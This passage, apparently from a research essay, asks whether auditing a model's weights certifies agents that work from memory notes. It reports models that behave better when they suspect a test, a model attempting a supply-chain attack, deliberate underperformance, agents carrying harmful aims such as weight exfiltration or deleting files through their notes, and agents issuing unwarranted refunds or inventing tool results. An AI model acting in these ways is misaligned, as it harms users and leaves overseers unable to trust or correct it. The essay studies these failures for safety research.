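If $p$ is 10%, a clean audit lowers it to about 1.5% with the 86.6% detection rate, but only to about 8% with the 22.2% rate. A real auditor doesn't know which type of model they are auditing. Repeating the audit helps with aims that the agent finds some of the time, but helps less with those it nearly always misses. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations. On the easiest type of model, it identified scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16.

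Anthropic has also tested its own audit process in a similar way. In one exercise, an automated agent working alone found 7 of 10 odd behaviours, though these came from instructions in the context rather than from training. In another, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine it and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Anthropic had not trained those three to conceal what they were doing.

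In the most recent exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after the model had been used in several contexts with the same external memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, even though the model had not been trained to hide it. The tendency to write bugs was in the weights, where an audit is supposed to find it, but the auditors' tests did not reproduce the history of memory use that triggered it. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did catch the harmful behaviour, and its tools for monitoring training runs flagged the data that had produced it.

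### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model may mention its suspicion in its reasoning, or the suspicion may be visible only in its activations. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

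A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass most tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the sessions it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of audit sessions and 5% of ordinary ones, it will misbehave in

$$0.04 \times 2\% = 0.08\% \quad \text{of audit sessions and} \quad 0.95 \times 2\% = 1.9\% \quad \text{of ordinary ones.}$$

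In 1,000 sessions, an auditor would expect to see less than one failure, while customers would see 19. More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the audit, but not of the rate customers experience.

Apart from the 96%, these figures are invented, and even that one needs careful interpretation, because a model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that it doesn't matter and carry on as usual. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this "evaluation invariance" and argues that auditors should measure it. Anthropic has a white-box estimate that is closer to the real worry. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts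 reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema finds little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

One way to find out is to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested and run the tests again. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by inhibiting internal representations related to evaluation awareness. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaved badly only when it thought the stakes were real. Anthropic relies more on monitoring its staff's everyday use of the model, where there is no test for the model to recognise. However, everyday use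 is less varied and less adversarial than an audit.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its bad behaviour look less serious than it is. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning refers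 to a simulation. That seems right, since the model could make the same reasoning error in real use.

### METR's review of a low-risk finding

Developers combine audit results with other evidence when they judge how risky a model is. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic makes a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Anthropic rates such unknown misalignment as "unlikely" based on the audit alone, and as "very unlikely" based on the audit, experience with earlier models and two arguments about training.

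METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

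The review also has limits. It was fairly lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

So METR and Anthropic agreed on the level of risk but disagreed about how much the evidence on alignment had established. The disagreement will matter more as models improve. If the risk is low because a model couldn't carry out a harmful plan undetected, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and Anthropic has already released Mythos 5.2. The evidence about capabilities is also open to doubt. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce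 monitoring. AISI's auditing game suggests that black-box tests could miss this.

Taylor, lead author of AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, is more optimistic about present-day audits. In Taylor's personal view, auditors can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have designed into a model, if the model is aware of it. Taylor gives white-box techniques and prefilling as examples of how they can do this, but expects it to get harder as models become more capable of subversion and more aware of their situation.

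### Why inspecting internals still samples contexts

Most white-box methods, which look inside the model, still require the auditor to choose contexts, because they read activations $h_\ell(x)$ that don't exist until the model processes some input $x$. In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all used activations from 50 generic prompts. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is also learned from activations on a particular body of text. Researchers can compare a model's weights before and after training without running it, but they generally need activations to say what a change means.

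A white-box tool can still reveal more from each context than a behavioural test can. The model that is sceptical of AI regulation shows its scepticism only when discussing specific legislation. Even so, the sparse autoencoder found features related to AI governance and regulation on the generic prompts, and the auditing agent's success rate on the easiest type of model rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. The aim was apparently detectable outside the situations that trigger it. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. A plausible explanation is that none of the 50 prompts related to Anthropic, so there was little in the activations to find.

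How much this matters depends on how narrow the trigger is. Anthropic describes misalignment as coherent if it influences most of what a model does, and as context-dependent if only certain inputs bring it out. Suppose a fraction $c$ of contexts brings it out, and the auditor examines $n$ contexts at random with a tool that never misses. The chance of finding it is

$$1 - (1 - c)^n.$$

With 300 contexts, this is about 95% if $c$ is 1%, but only 0.3% if $c$ is 1 in 100,000. An auditing agent searches more cleverly than this, but it can't search for a trigger that nobody has thought of. Anthropic therefore gives its audits more weight as evidence against coherent misalignment. For narrow misalignment, it relies more on internal use and monitoring.

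Anthropic considers the narrow kind less dangerous, partly because a model misaligned only in rare contexts would struggle to pursue a plan from one context to the next. It makes an exception for a model that can exert significant control over its later inputs, and an agent that writes its own notes file has some of that control. Testing models in contexts with a history can also reveal differences that an auditor would miss by starting fresh. One of Anthropic's external partners gave an early version of Mythos Preview the record of an AI research project in which the agent had already taken small steps to undermine the work. The model was more than twice as likely as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to actively continue the sabotage. The record was artificial, so the result doesn't show that the model would have started the sabotage by itself.

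## Whether a result about the model carries over to the model with its documents

The argument that a clean audit in January doesn't cover the shop's agent in June, when it works from notes the auditor never saw, has four premises:

1. The agent's behaviour depends on its context $x$ as well as its weights $w$.
2. Documents change $x$ after the audit.
3. The audit cannot cover every document that may arise.
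4. Some of those documents would lead an otherwise safe model to act unsafely.

If all four hold, a certificate for $w$ alone does not cover the model together with its documents.

This conclusion concerns what the auditor has shown, so the agent could still be safe in June. The conclusion also doesn't strictly need premise 4. Even if nobody knows whether dangerous documents exist, the certificate lacks support for contexts that include new notes. Premise 4 matters more for deciding how worried to be.

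Let $f_w(x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ acts unsafely in context $x$. Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a general claim about behaviour, but it matters for safety only if $f_w(x)$ varies with $x$. A model that answered "no" to everything would be useless, but it would stay safe whatever its notes contained. Premise 2 holds for any agent that keeps notes. The shop could make it false by erasing the file after every session, but then the second session would have to find the payment fault again.

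### How far a sample of contexts reaches

Premise 3 sounds obvious, but an audit doesn't have to cover everything if it can sample well. If the auditor tests 3,000 independently drawn contexts instead of 1,000 and still sees no failures, the 95% bound on the failure rate falls from about 0.3% to about 0.1%. The chance of seeing no failures at a true rate of $p$ is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops to 5% when

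$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Even a failure rate of 0.1% per session may be too high for some uses. At that rate, an agent has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 sessions.

The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 contexts are independent, which is easy to get wrong when notes are involved. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested how agents use notes from earlier sessions. In one experiment they ran 600 trials per condition with only six notes, and they warn that these are not 600 independent samples of how notes form. Suppose the auditor's 3,000 runs used just 30 different notes files, and a bad file nearly always caused a failure. The auditor would then learn little more about how common bad files are than from 30 runs, and the bound would be about 9.5%.

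A bigger difficulty is that the bound applies only to contexts like those sampled. Let $P$ be the distribution that the auditor drew from and $Q$ the distribution that the shop's agent meets in June. If no context is more than $r$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then

$$\sum_x Q(x) f_w(x) \le r \sum_x P(x) f_w(x).$$

With $r = 50$, a bound of 0.1% in the audit becomes a bound of 5% in the shop. If the auditor started every test with an empty memory, contexts containing notes could not appear in the audit. No finite $r$ works for these contexts, so the audit gives no statistical bound on them.

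The auditor could add notes to the tests, but notes can be harmless separately and dangerous together. Suppose one note reads "Refunds under £50 need no approval" and another reads "The bank sometimes rejects large refunds, so split them into smaller ones." Each might be good advice, but an agent that follows both could pay out £2,000 without asking anyone. A store of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. If each of 3,000 tests included 20 notes chosen at random, the audit would cover about 68% of the pairs but only about 2% of the triples.

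These counts do limited damage, because most combinations are irrelevant and the precision of a random sample doesn't depend on the number of possibilities. If the auditor could draw 3,000 contexts at random from those the agent will encounter, the 0.1% bound would hold whether there were a million possible combinations or a trillion. So premise 3 is true, but the auditor's main problem is getting a representative sample of documents that don't exist yet.

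### The history behind a memory store

An auditor might try to create such documents in advance. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* explains why this could fail. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, is worried about an AI that is aligned when people start using it, or that schemes only occasionally, and becomes a consistent schemer through what it writes to long-term memory. (A scheming AI covertly works against the people overseeing it.)

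In Redwood's example, an AI dislikes some aspect of how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually does little about this, but it occasionally writes a striking note in a memory bank that humans can't read, to make future instances more inclined to improve AI welfare. Over time, this inclination might grow into a value strong enough to motivate taking power over the developer.

Such notes could spread through selection. Unlike an instance that cares only about today's task, an instance that wants long-term influence has a motive to pass its values on, because later instances can then act on them. Values that favor long-term influence might therefore become more common in the store even if they start out very rare.

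Redwood grants that an auditor may be able to build a synthetic memory bank as large as the real one. But it is difficult to reproduce the long chain of events that produces the real one, in which the model writes notes over many sessions, keeping some and dropping others. A deployment can also be far larger than any auditing budget could cover.

Invented figures illustrate both problems. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 writes a note that encourages later sessions to copy it. An audit of 3,000 sessions has a 26% chance of including at least one such session, while a deployment of a million sessions will include about 100. What happens next depends on $R$, the average number of new copies that each copy produces before it drops out of use. After 50 rounds of copying, one note becomes about 117 on average if $R$ is 1.1, but has almost certainly disappeared if $R$ is 0.9. An audit that starts each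 test afresh can't estimate $R$. $R$ is also hard to measure in a small synthetic store, because it depends on what else the store contains. Notes compete for space in the context, and a session may delete one note because another contradicts it.

Redwood Research calls the risk "currently speculative", because nobody has seen a clear example and it is uncertain what form the memories would take. Selection might also favour careless shortcuts over long-term scheming, because a note that helps with current work is used and copied right away, while one that serves a distant plan has to survive many clean-ups before it has any effect.

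But the point about audits also applies to careless shortcuts. The refund note from the shop's email agent could spread the same way without any instance intending it. This is partly why Redwood suggests repeating audits while a system is in use.

### Whether a dangerous document must exist

Liang and colleagues provide direct evidence for premise 4. They found that notes from ordinary, well-meant requests made several models act unsafely more often, with no change to the weights. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) add a theoretical argument in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, where they proved that, under certain assumptions, some text will always make a model misbehave.

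They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything, and good training makes it small. Reading text changes the weights of the components, much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Each sentence that is more probable under the bad component than under the rest of the mixture increases that component's weight.

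Let $\beta$ measure how much evidence a sentence from the bad component provides on average (formally, a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two components). Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad component, where $\epsilon$ is the remaining gap on a scale of behaviour from −1 to +1. The length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds the same few sentences each time.

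The researchers estimated ranges for these quantities in Meta's Llama models. The values most favourable to safety are 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 for $\beta$. The bad component then has a weight of about 1 in 10 trillion. Even so, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives 7.2, so eight sentences are enough, and a notes file can easily be longer than that.

Another theorem is more encouraging for agents with memories. If the model first reads text typical of its good component, the length of bad text that guarantees misbehaviour grows in proportion to the length of that good text. With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimated in one experiment, 100 well-behaved sentences add roughly 150 sentences to the guaranteed length, plus some smaller terms. A long record of good conduct might therefore give some protection, although shorter bad text might also cause misbehaviour.

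The theorems assume that the bad component stays bad whatever it reads and remains distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer. Nobody can extract these components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues estimated the numbers using separately trained models as stand-ins. If training removed a behaviour altogether, $\alpha$ would be zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The researchers also suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail.

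The main question for the shop is whether a harmful document might actually turn up, since the theorem shows only that one exists in principle. The prompts in the proof are sampled from the bad component, so they read like the work of a badly behaved writer. An attacker could supply eight such sentences, but an agent that repairs payment software is unlikely to write them by accident. The theorem therefore supports premise 4 if the shop has to worry about every possible document, but supports it much less if the shop controls who can write to the file.

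### What a fixed model can compute with a memory

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a language model with fixed weights, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, can run any algorithm when it runs in a loop with an external memory. Without a memory, a model that reads text of limited length and always gives the same answer to the same input is a finite automaton, a much weaker kind of machine.

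Schuurmans built a harness in which one memory location holds the next prompt. The harness inserts any stored values the prompt refers to and sends the prompt to the model. The model's answer contains assignments, such as a new value for a location or the name of the next prompt. A simple text-matching program copies these into the memory, and the cycle repeats until the next prompt is "halt".

Schuurmans then wrote prompts that make this system imitate a universal Turing machine, a theoretical device that can carry out any algorithm given the right starting data. This particular machine has 15 states and reads one of two symbols at each step. One state ignores the symbol, so there are 29 cases to check. The model gave the correct answer in all 29. Because its output was deterministic, this proved that the system would imitate the machine correctly for any number of steps.

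In effect, Schuurmans tested the model on every context it could meet in this system, which is far more than an auditor could do with an ordinary agent. Yet nobody can predict what the system will do just from knowing that the model passed all 29 tests, because the memory determines which computation the system performs. No general method can even determine from the starting memory whether the system will ever stop. An auditor who knows how a model behaves at every step may still be unable to predict the result of many steps.

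Schuurmans's proof requires unlimited memory, deterministic output and prompts that took considerable effort to design. The technique failed with some other models, and Schuurmans could not get the model used in the proof to handle "if, then, else" instructions reliably. A shop's notes file is nothing like a program built from such prompts. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), a follow-up, criticises the construction for relying on external text-matching programs and argues that a language model can be universal without an external memory. If so, the difficulty of predicting a long computation isn't specific to agents with documents and could also arise within one very long session.

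### Certifying a bounded system

Results of this kind show that no method can work for every possible system, but they don't rule out certifying a particular one. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it will stop, but it is easy to prove that a program that counts to ten will.

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use it to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they argue that developers can build provably aligned systems from parts and operations that they have already proved safe.

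One design by Melo and colleagues puts a judge after the model to check each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable output from any model that always finishes its computation, provided the judge is right. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also point out that placing the model in an agent loop can break the guarantee, because the loop may never end and the judge assesses only single outputs. Limiting the number of steps solves the first problem, but the second requires a judge that can assess a whole sequence, such as a series of small refunds.

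A shop could bound the memory as well. Suppose the repair agent must use a form in place of free text. For each of three repairs it can enter "not started", "in progress" or "done", and it can also record whether the tests pass and whether it needs a human. There are then

$$3^3 \times 2 \times 2 = 108$$

possible memories, so 3,000 test runs would cover each one about 28 times. Premise 3 would be false for this shop's notes, though customers' messages and program files would still vary. But the agent would have nowhere to record that the fault appears only when the bank is slow to reply, which was the most useful thing it learned in the first session.

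Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though the check might take impossibly long. But no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Only a system that has stopped changing in relevant ways can have a lasting certificate, and Gumbau Mezquita would call such a system narrow rather than general.

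This resembles the problem of notes, since each session changes the memory that the next one reads. But the theorem is about systems that can rewrite themselves without restriction. A shop that limits what its agent can write, or checks each change before the next session reads it, only has to assess its own agent's changes. These safeguards sacrifice some generality or speed, but many businesses accept similar losses with their human staff.

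Another approach lets the agent keep free-form notes and certifies the actions it takes based on them. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) places a controller between the agent and its tools. In the paper's example, an agent's memory indicates that a folder contains only temporary files, so the agent proposes to delete it. The controller allows the deletion only if it would be safe in every situation the agent might plausibly be in, including one where the folder now holds shared results. Otherwise, the controller looks for an easy check that would show whether deletion is safe, such as finding out who owns the folder, or hands the decision to someone else.

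The controller's guarantee has an explicit form. If the list of situations includes the true one, the controller keeps it on the list with probability of at least $1-a$, where $a$ is a risk level that the operator chooses. Let $b$ be the probability that the controller never thought of the true situation. The probability of an unsafe action is then at most

$$b + (1-b)\,a.$$

With $a = 5\%$ and $b = 2\%$, this is 6.9%. In a simulator, an agent that acted on the most plausible situation did something unsafe in 41.2% of episodes, and the controller reduced this to 2.6% while completing 97.4% of tasks. The true situation was always on the list in these main tests, so $b$ was zero. In a real shop, $b$ might be larger than $a$. The risk level is also meaningful only if future cases resemble past ones, and Akewar and Ranjan recommend recalibrating when the rules for memory change. The certificate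 covers the model, its memory and the controller together, so it would not apply to the same model without the controller.

### Certifying a disposition

A defender of model audits can reply that these precautions may be unnecessary, because a good enough model would make premise 4 false. If an audit could show that the model refuses harmful aims whatever document proposes them, $f_w(x)$ would be close to zero even in contexts with notes that no auditor had seen. The certificate would still be about $w$, but it would cover the June notes in advance.

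This reply is sound if the model has such a disposition, and the theoretical results don't rule that out. To establish that it does, an auditor would have to go beyond an ordinary audit and search for notes that defeat the model, as an attacker would. Testing a random sample of typical notes would provide little evidence about unusual ones. The notes would need to vary in apparent author, age and whether they give an order or describe a situation. Sampling alone would also require about 300,000 independent notes, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 notes from some population defeat the model.

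The auditor would also need to know which failures the memory caused. To isolate these, Al-Tawaha and colleagues generate two responses for each request and each length of memory, using the same base model and settings. An automated judge assesses the responses of office assistants, and it agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of 855 pairs. For agents with tools, the researchers plant unique strings in credential files and check whether they appear in the agent's replies, saved files or tool calls. This catches an agent that keeps a password out of its reply but writes it to a log.

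Evidence about mechanisms would help most. If auditors could show that the model uses the same internal process to assess a proposed action whether the idea came from a user, a notes file or a shared log, good results for one source would support predictions about the others. White-box tools performed poorly in AuditBench, which suggests that auditors are not yet close to showing this.

Liang and colleagues' results give the reply some support. They gave agents notes from earlier sessions in which a user had asked the agent to stop seeking confirmation during minor coding chores. In simulated high-stakes tasks that called for checking with the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in about 80% of episodes. Claude Fable 5 did so in about 5%, compared with about 1% without notes. Each model read notes it had written itself, so some of the difference may come from how the models write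 notes, but either way the weights matter a great deal.

But 5% is a high failure rate for irreversible actions, and resistance in one area may not extend to another. The researchers also created notes from conversations in which users complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through. With these notes, Fable 5 said that about 54% of sound arguments were flawed, compared with at most 4% without the notes. An auditor who tested only permission notes would have overestimated how well this model resists its memory.

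### Notes with nothing to refuse

The disposition reply works best for notes such as "Switch off the audit log before each release", because a model can recognise the proposal and reject it. It is much harder to say what a model should refuse in a note such as "The user doesn't want to be asked for confirmation." The preference is reasonable, the user did express it, and an assistant that ignored it would be annoying. The harm comes from applying it to a situation the user did not have in mind, such as a payment of $1.2 million to an unverified account.

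Liang and colleagues describe this in terms of scope. Let $H$ be the original conversation and $m$ the note. Then $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ is the set of situations in which the conversation justifies the preference, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ is the set that the note covers as written. Sometimes the agent writes too broad a note, so that $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ includes situations outside $\mathrm{sc}(H)$. The agent can also read an accurate note and infer a broader rule than the one written down. A filter for malicious content would miss both errors because neither involves malicious content.

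The first kind of error limits what any disposition can achieve. Suppose one shop owner told the agent to stop asking before deleting old files, while another, after considering the matter, told it to stop asking before doing anything, including making payments. Both agents wrote "Owner does not want to be asked for confirmation." If the two contexts are otherwise identical, the model will have the same probability of making an unconfirmed payment in both shops, however good its weights are, because the notes omit what the owners said differently.

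A model could still be safe in both shops if it always asked before making a large payment, whatever its notes contained. An audit could test for that disposition, and it may be the right one to train. But the second owner would keep getting questions after explicitly asking for them to stop. A certificate for a disposition would have to state how much the model will disregard instructions in this way. Otherwise, a developer could pass the audit with a model that treats every note as suspect.

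Because of the second kind of error, an auditor can't assume that a note is safe to leave out of the tests just because it looks narrow. Liang and colleagues had a model rate the breadth of each permission note. Even the narrower notes led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this failure, so these rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

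The problem gets worse as memories age. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes memory as potentially "silently authoritative", because an agent may later treat a passing remark as established knowledge. The first owner's remark about old files could come to be treated as a policy about payments because nobody remembers where it came from.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

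In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that, with a few exceptions, people can't answer safety questions by looking at a model alone, because safety depends on where and how someone uses it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences elsewhere, for instance in email scanners.

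The two shops have a similar problem, because the model lacks a decisive fact. However, Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about deliberate misuse, and they expect their argument to apply less strongly to accidents. Nobody in the shop is hiding the relevant facts from the model, as an adversary would, and the agent can often ask the owner or look up the original conversation. A disposition to do so is a property of the weights and would prevent some of these accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that testing and aligning models is useful, and that a few kinds of output are harmful however they are used.

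In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting in which people use it. O'Keefe thinks that finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either don't help.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. O'Keefe asks where to make improvements, and training a model to check before irreversible actions could protect thousands of shops at once. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what examining a model alone can show, which is closer to the question about certificates. The weights could be the best place to prevent a failure even if an audit of them can't show that a particular shop is free of it. The shop's owner could reasonably ask the developer how often the model makes large payments without confirmation when its notes permit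 them, but the developer has no way of knowing whether the owner ever gave that permission.

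## Experiments that change the memory and leave the weights fixed

Two large studies changed an agent's notes while leaving its weights fixed. In one, agents refused fewer harmful requests after reading notes from ordinary work. In the other, researchers gave an agent an unwanted aim and tested whether it would adopt that aim from its notes in a later session that began without it.

### Notes from ordinary coding work

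Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined agents that learn from experience. One agent, SE-Agent, solves programming problems, summarises the strategies that worked and reads those summaries when it starts a new problem. The researchers ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba, for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. They then gave the model 160 requests to write malicious software, once without the summaries in memory and once with them.

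Without the memory, the model refused 99.4% of the requests. With it, the model refused only 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% (1 request) to 20.6% (33 requests). In the other 40 cases, the model didn't refuse, but the judge, another language model, gave its code an intermediate mark for being irrelevant or incomplete. The memory also raised the share of 50 programming problems that the agent solved from 46% to 60%, so a developer would have a good reason to keep the memory.

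It is odd that notes from fixing ordinary bugs weakened the agent's refusals of requests for malware. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without thinking critically about it. But the agent with the memory also had a longer context and an instruction to use its strategies and memories to complete the task. The comparison has no condition with neutral text of the same length, so part of the 45-point drop may come from the instruction or the length rather than from anything the agent had learned.

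This may not matter much to someone deploying such an agent, since memory systems often come with an instruction to use the memory. It matters more to someone reviewing the notes, because if any long record of coding work makes the model more compliant, a reviewer could read every line without finding anything to delete.

The wording of the instruction has some effect. When the researchers told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. This recovered more than a quarter of the lost refusals but left most of the damage in place. The agent still solved 60% of the programming problems, with no measured loss in performance.

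The effect also appeared in a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, which used a different memory system called AgentNet. Its refusal rate on the malware requests fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. This model was fairly compliant to begin with. In another of the paper's experiments, which used a different harness, it refused only 36.3% without any memory. Changing the harness alone can apparently shift the rate by ten points, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size.

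### A record of what customers liked

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases by hand, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case the model read memories of about six earlier interactions, three successful and three not, and then had to answer a new request. The memories made an inappropriate action look like a reliable way to succeed. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave an unsafe answer without the memories. With them, the models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average. Adding the advice to treat memories as reference only reduced this to 51.4%.

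In one customer service case, someone asked only about the exchange policy, and the agent issued a refund. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

The service agent's standing instructions defined success as a customer satisfaction score of 90 or higher, and the memory showed which actions had earned such scores. The memory, much like the shop's refund note, therefore gave the agent a belief about how to achieve an aim that came from its instructions.

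Because the researchers wrote these memories, the 40 cases don't show that an agent would accumulate such a record on its own. To test this, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both the customers and the agent. After each round the agent received a score and written feedback, which went into its memory. Every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test queries.

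The agent's safety stayed stable for a long time and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. An auditor who tested the agent with its memory at round 50 would have had no warning of the collapse. When other models in the study retrained their own weights, their safety declined gradually.

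The experiment covered one simulated history, with ten queries per test, so a single answer changes a result by ten percentage points. It shows that one incident can abruptly change an agent's behavior, but not how often this happens or how long it usually takes.

A smaller experiment gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool, which was deliberately broken. With a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 73.3% of the tasks, up from 63.3%. GPT-4.1 went from 60% to 70%. Each increase is three tasks, which could easily be chance.

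### Passing an aim from one session to the next

In those experiments, nobody gave the agent a harmful aim. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) started with an agent that had one but could not yet act on it. The paper tested whether the agent would record the aim in its memory, and whether a later session with no such aim of its own would carry it out.

In one of the 20 scenarios, a coding agent believes that pages outsiders can edit are dangerous and should be deleted. In the first session, it has a read-only task, no delete tool and no such pages in its copy of the project, but it can write to its memory, which the harness loads into every later session. In the second session, the agent has neutral standing instructions, an unrelated task and permission to delete files. It comes across a folder of wiki pages that holds the team's only copy of its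 operating instructions. If the agent deletes the folder, the aim has passed from one session to the next.

The other scenarios have the same structure. In some, the unwanted action is plainly harmful, such as copying the model's weights to an outside computer or deleting the only off-site backup. In others, it is undesirable only in context, such as softening an angry email that the user wanted sent word for word. The second session can complete the action with a specific tool call, so the researchers could check for it without asking another model to judge. They counted a run as a success only if the first session's note contained the aim and the second session then took the action. They discarded runs in which a model's private reasoning showed that it suspected a test.

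The researchers used two kinds of prompt to give the first session its aim. The explicit prompt named the unwanted action and could hint that later sessions would have to complete it. The values-only prompt described what the agent cared about and how it tended to behave, without telling it to take the action or save anything. The agent therefore had to work out for itself what to do and how to get it done later. As a control, the researchers ran the same pair of sessions with neutral instructions in both.

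The same model took part in both sessions. The study covered 11 models, but the combined rates exclude Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filter blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios.

| Share of runs in which the aim passed to the second session and it acted | Explicit aim | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 58% | 18% |
| Harmful scenarios | 48% | 14% |
| Undesirable scenarios | 68% | 22% |
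| Lowest rate for any model | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 4% (Mistral Medium) |
| Highest rate for any model | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

In the control, no model ever pursued the unwanted aim. In one scenario, for example, a bank customer looks suspicious but has only moved abroad. When the first session had neutral instructions, none of eight runs ended with Gemini 3.1 Pro reporting the customer for fraud in the second session. When the first session had either kind of unwanted prompt, the model reported the customer in seven runs out of eight. The second session's weights, instructions and task were the same in each case, and only the memory differed.

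This is strong evidence that text can carry an aim into a session that would otherwise lack it. The user might not find out about the resulting action, because the second session's visible output did not reveal it in 53% of the successful runs with an explicit aim.

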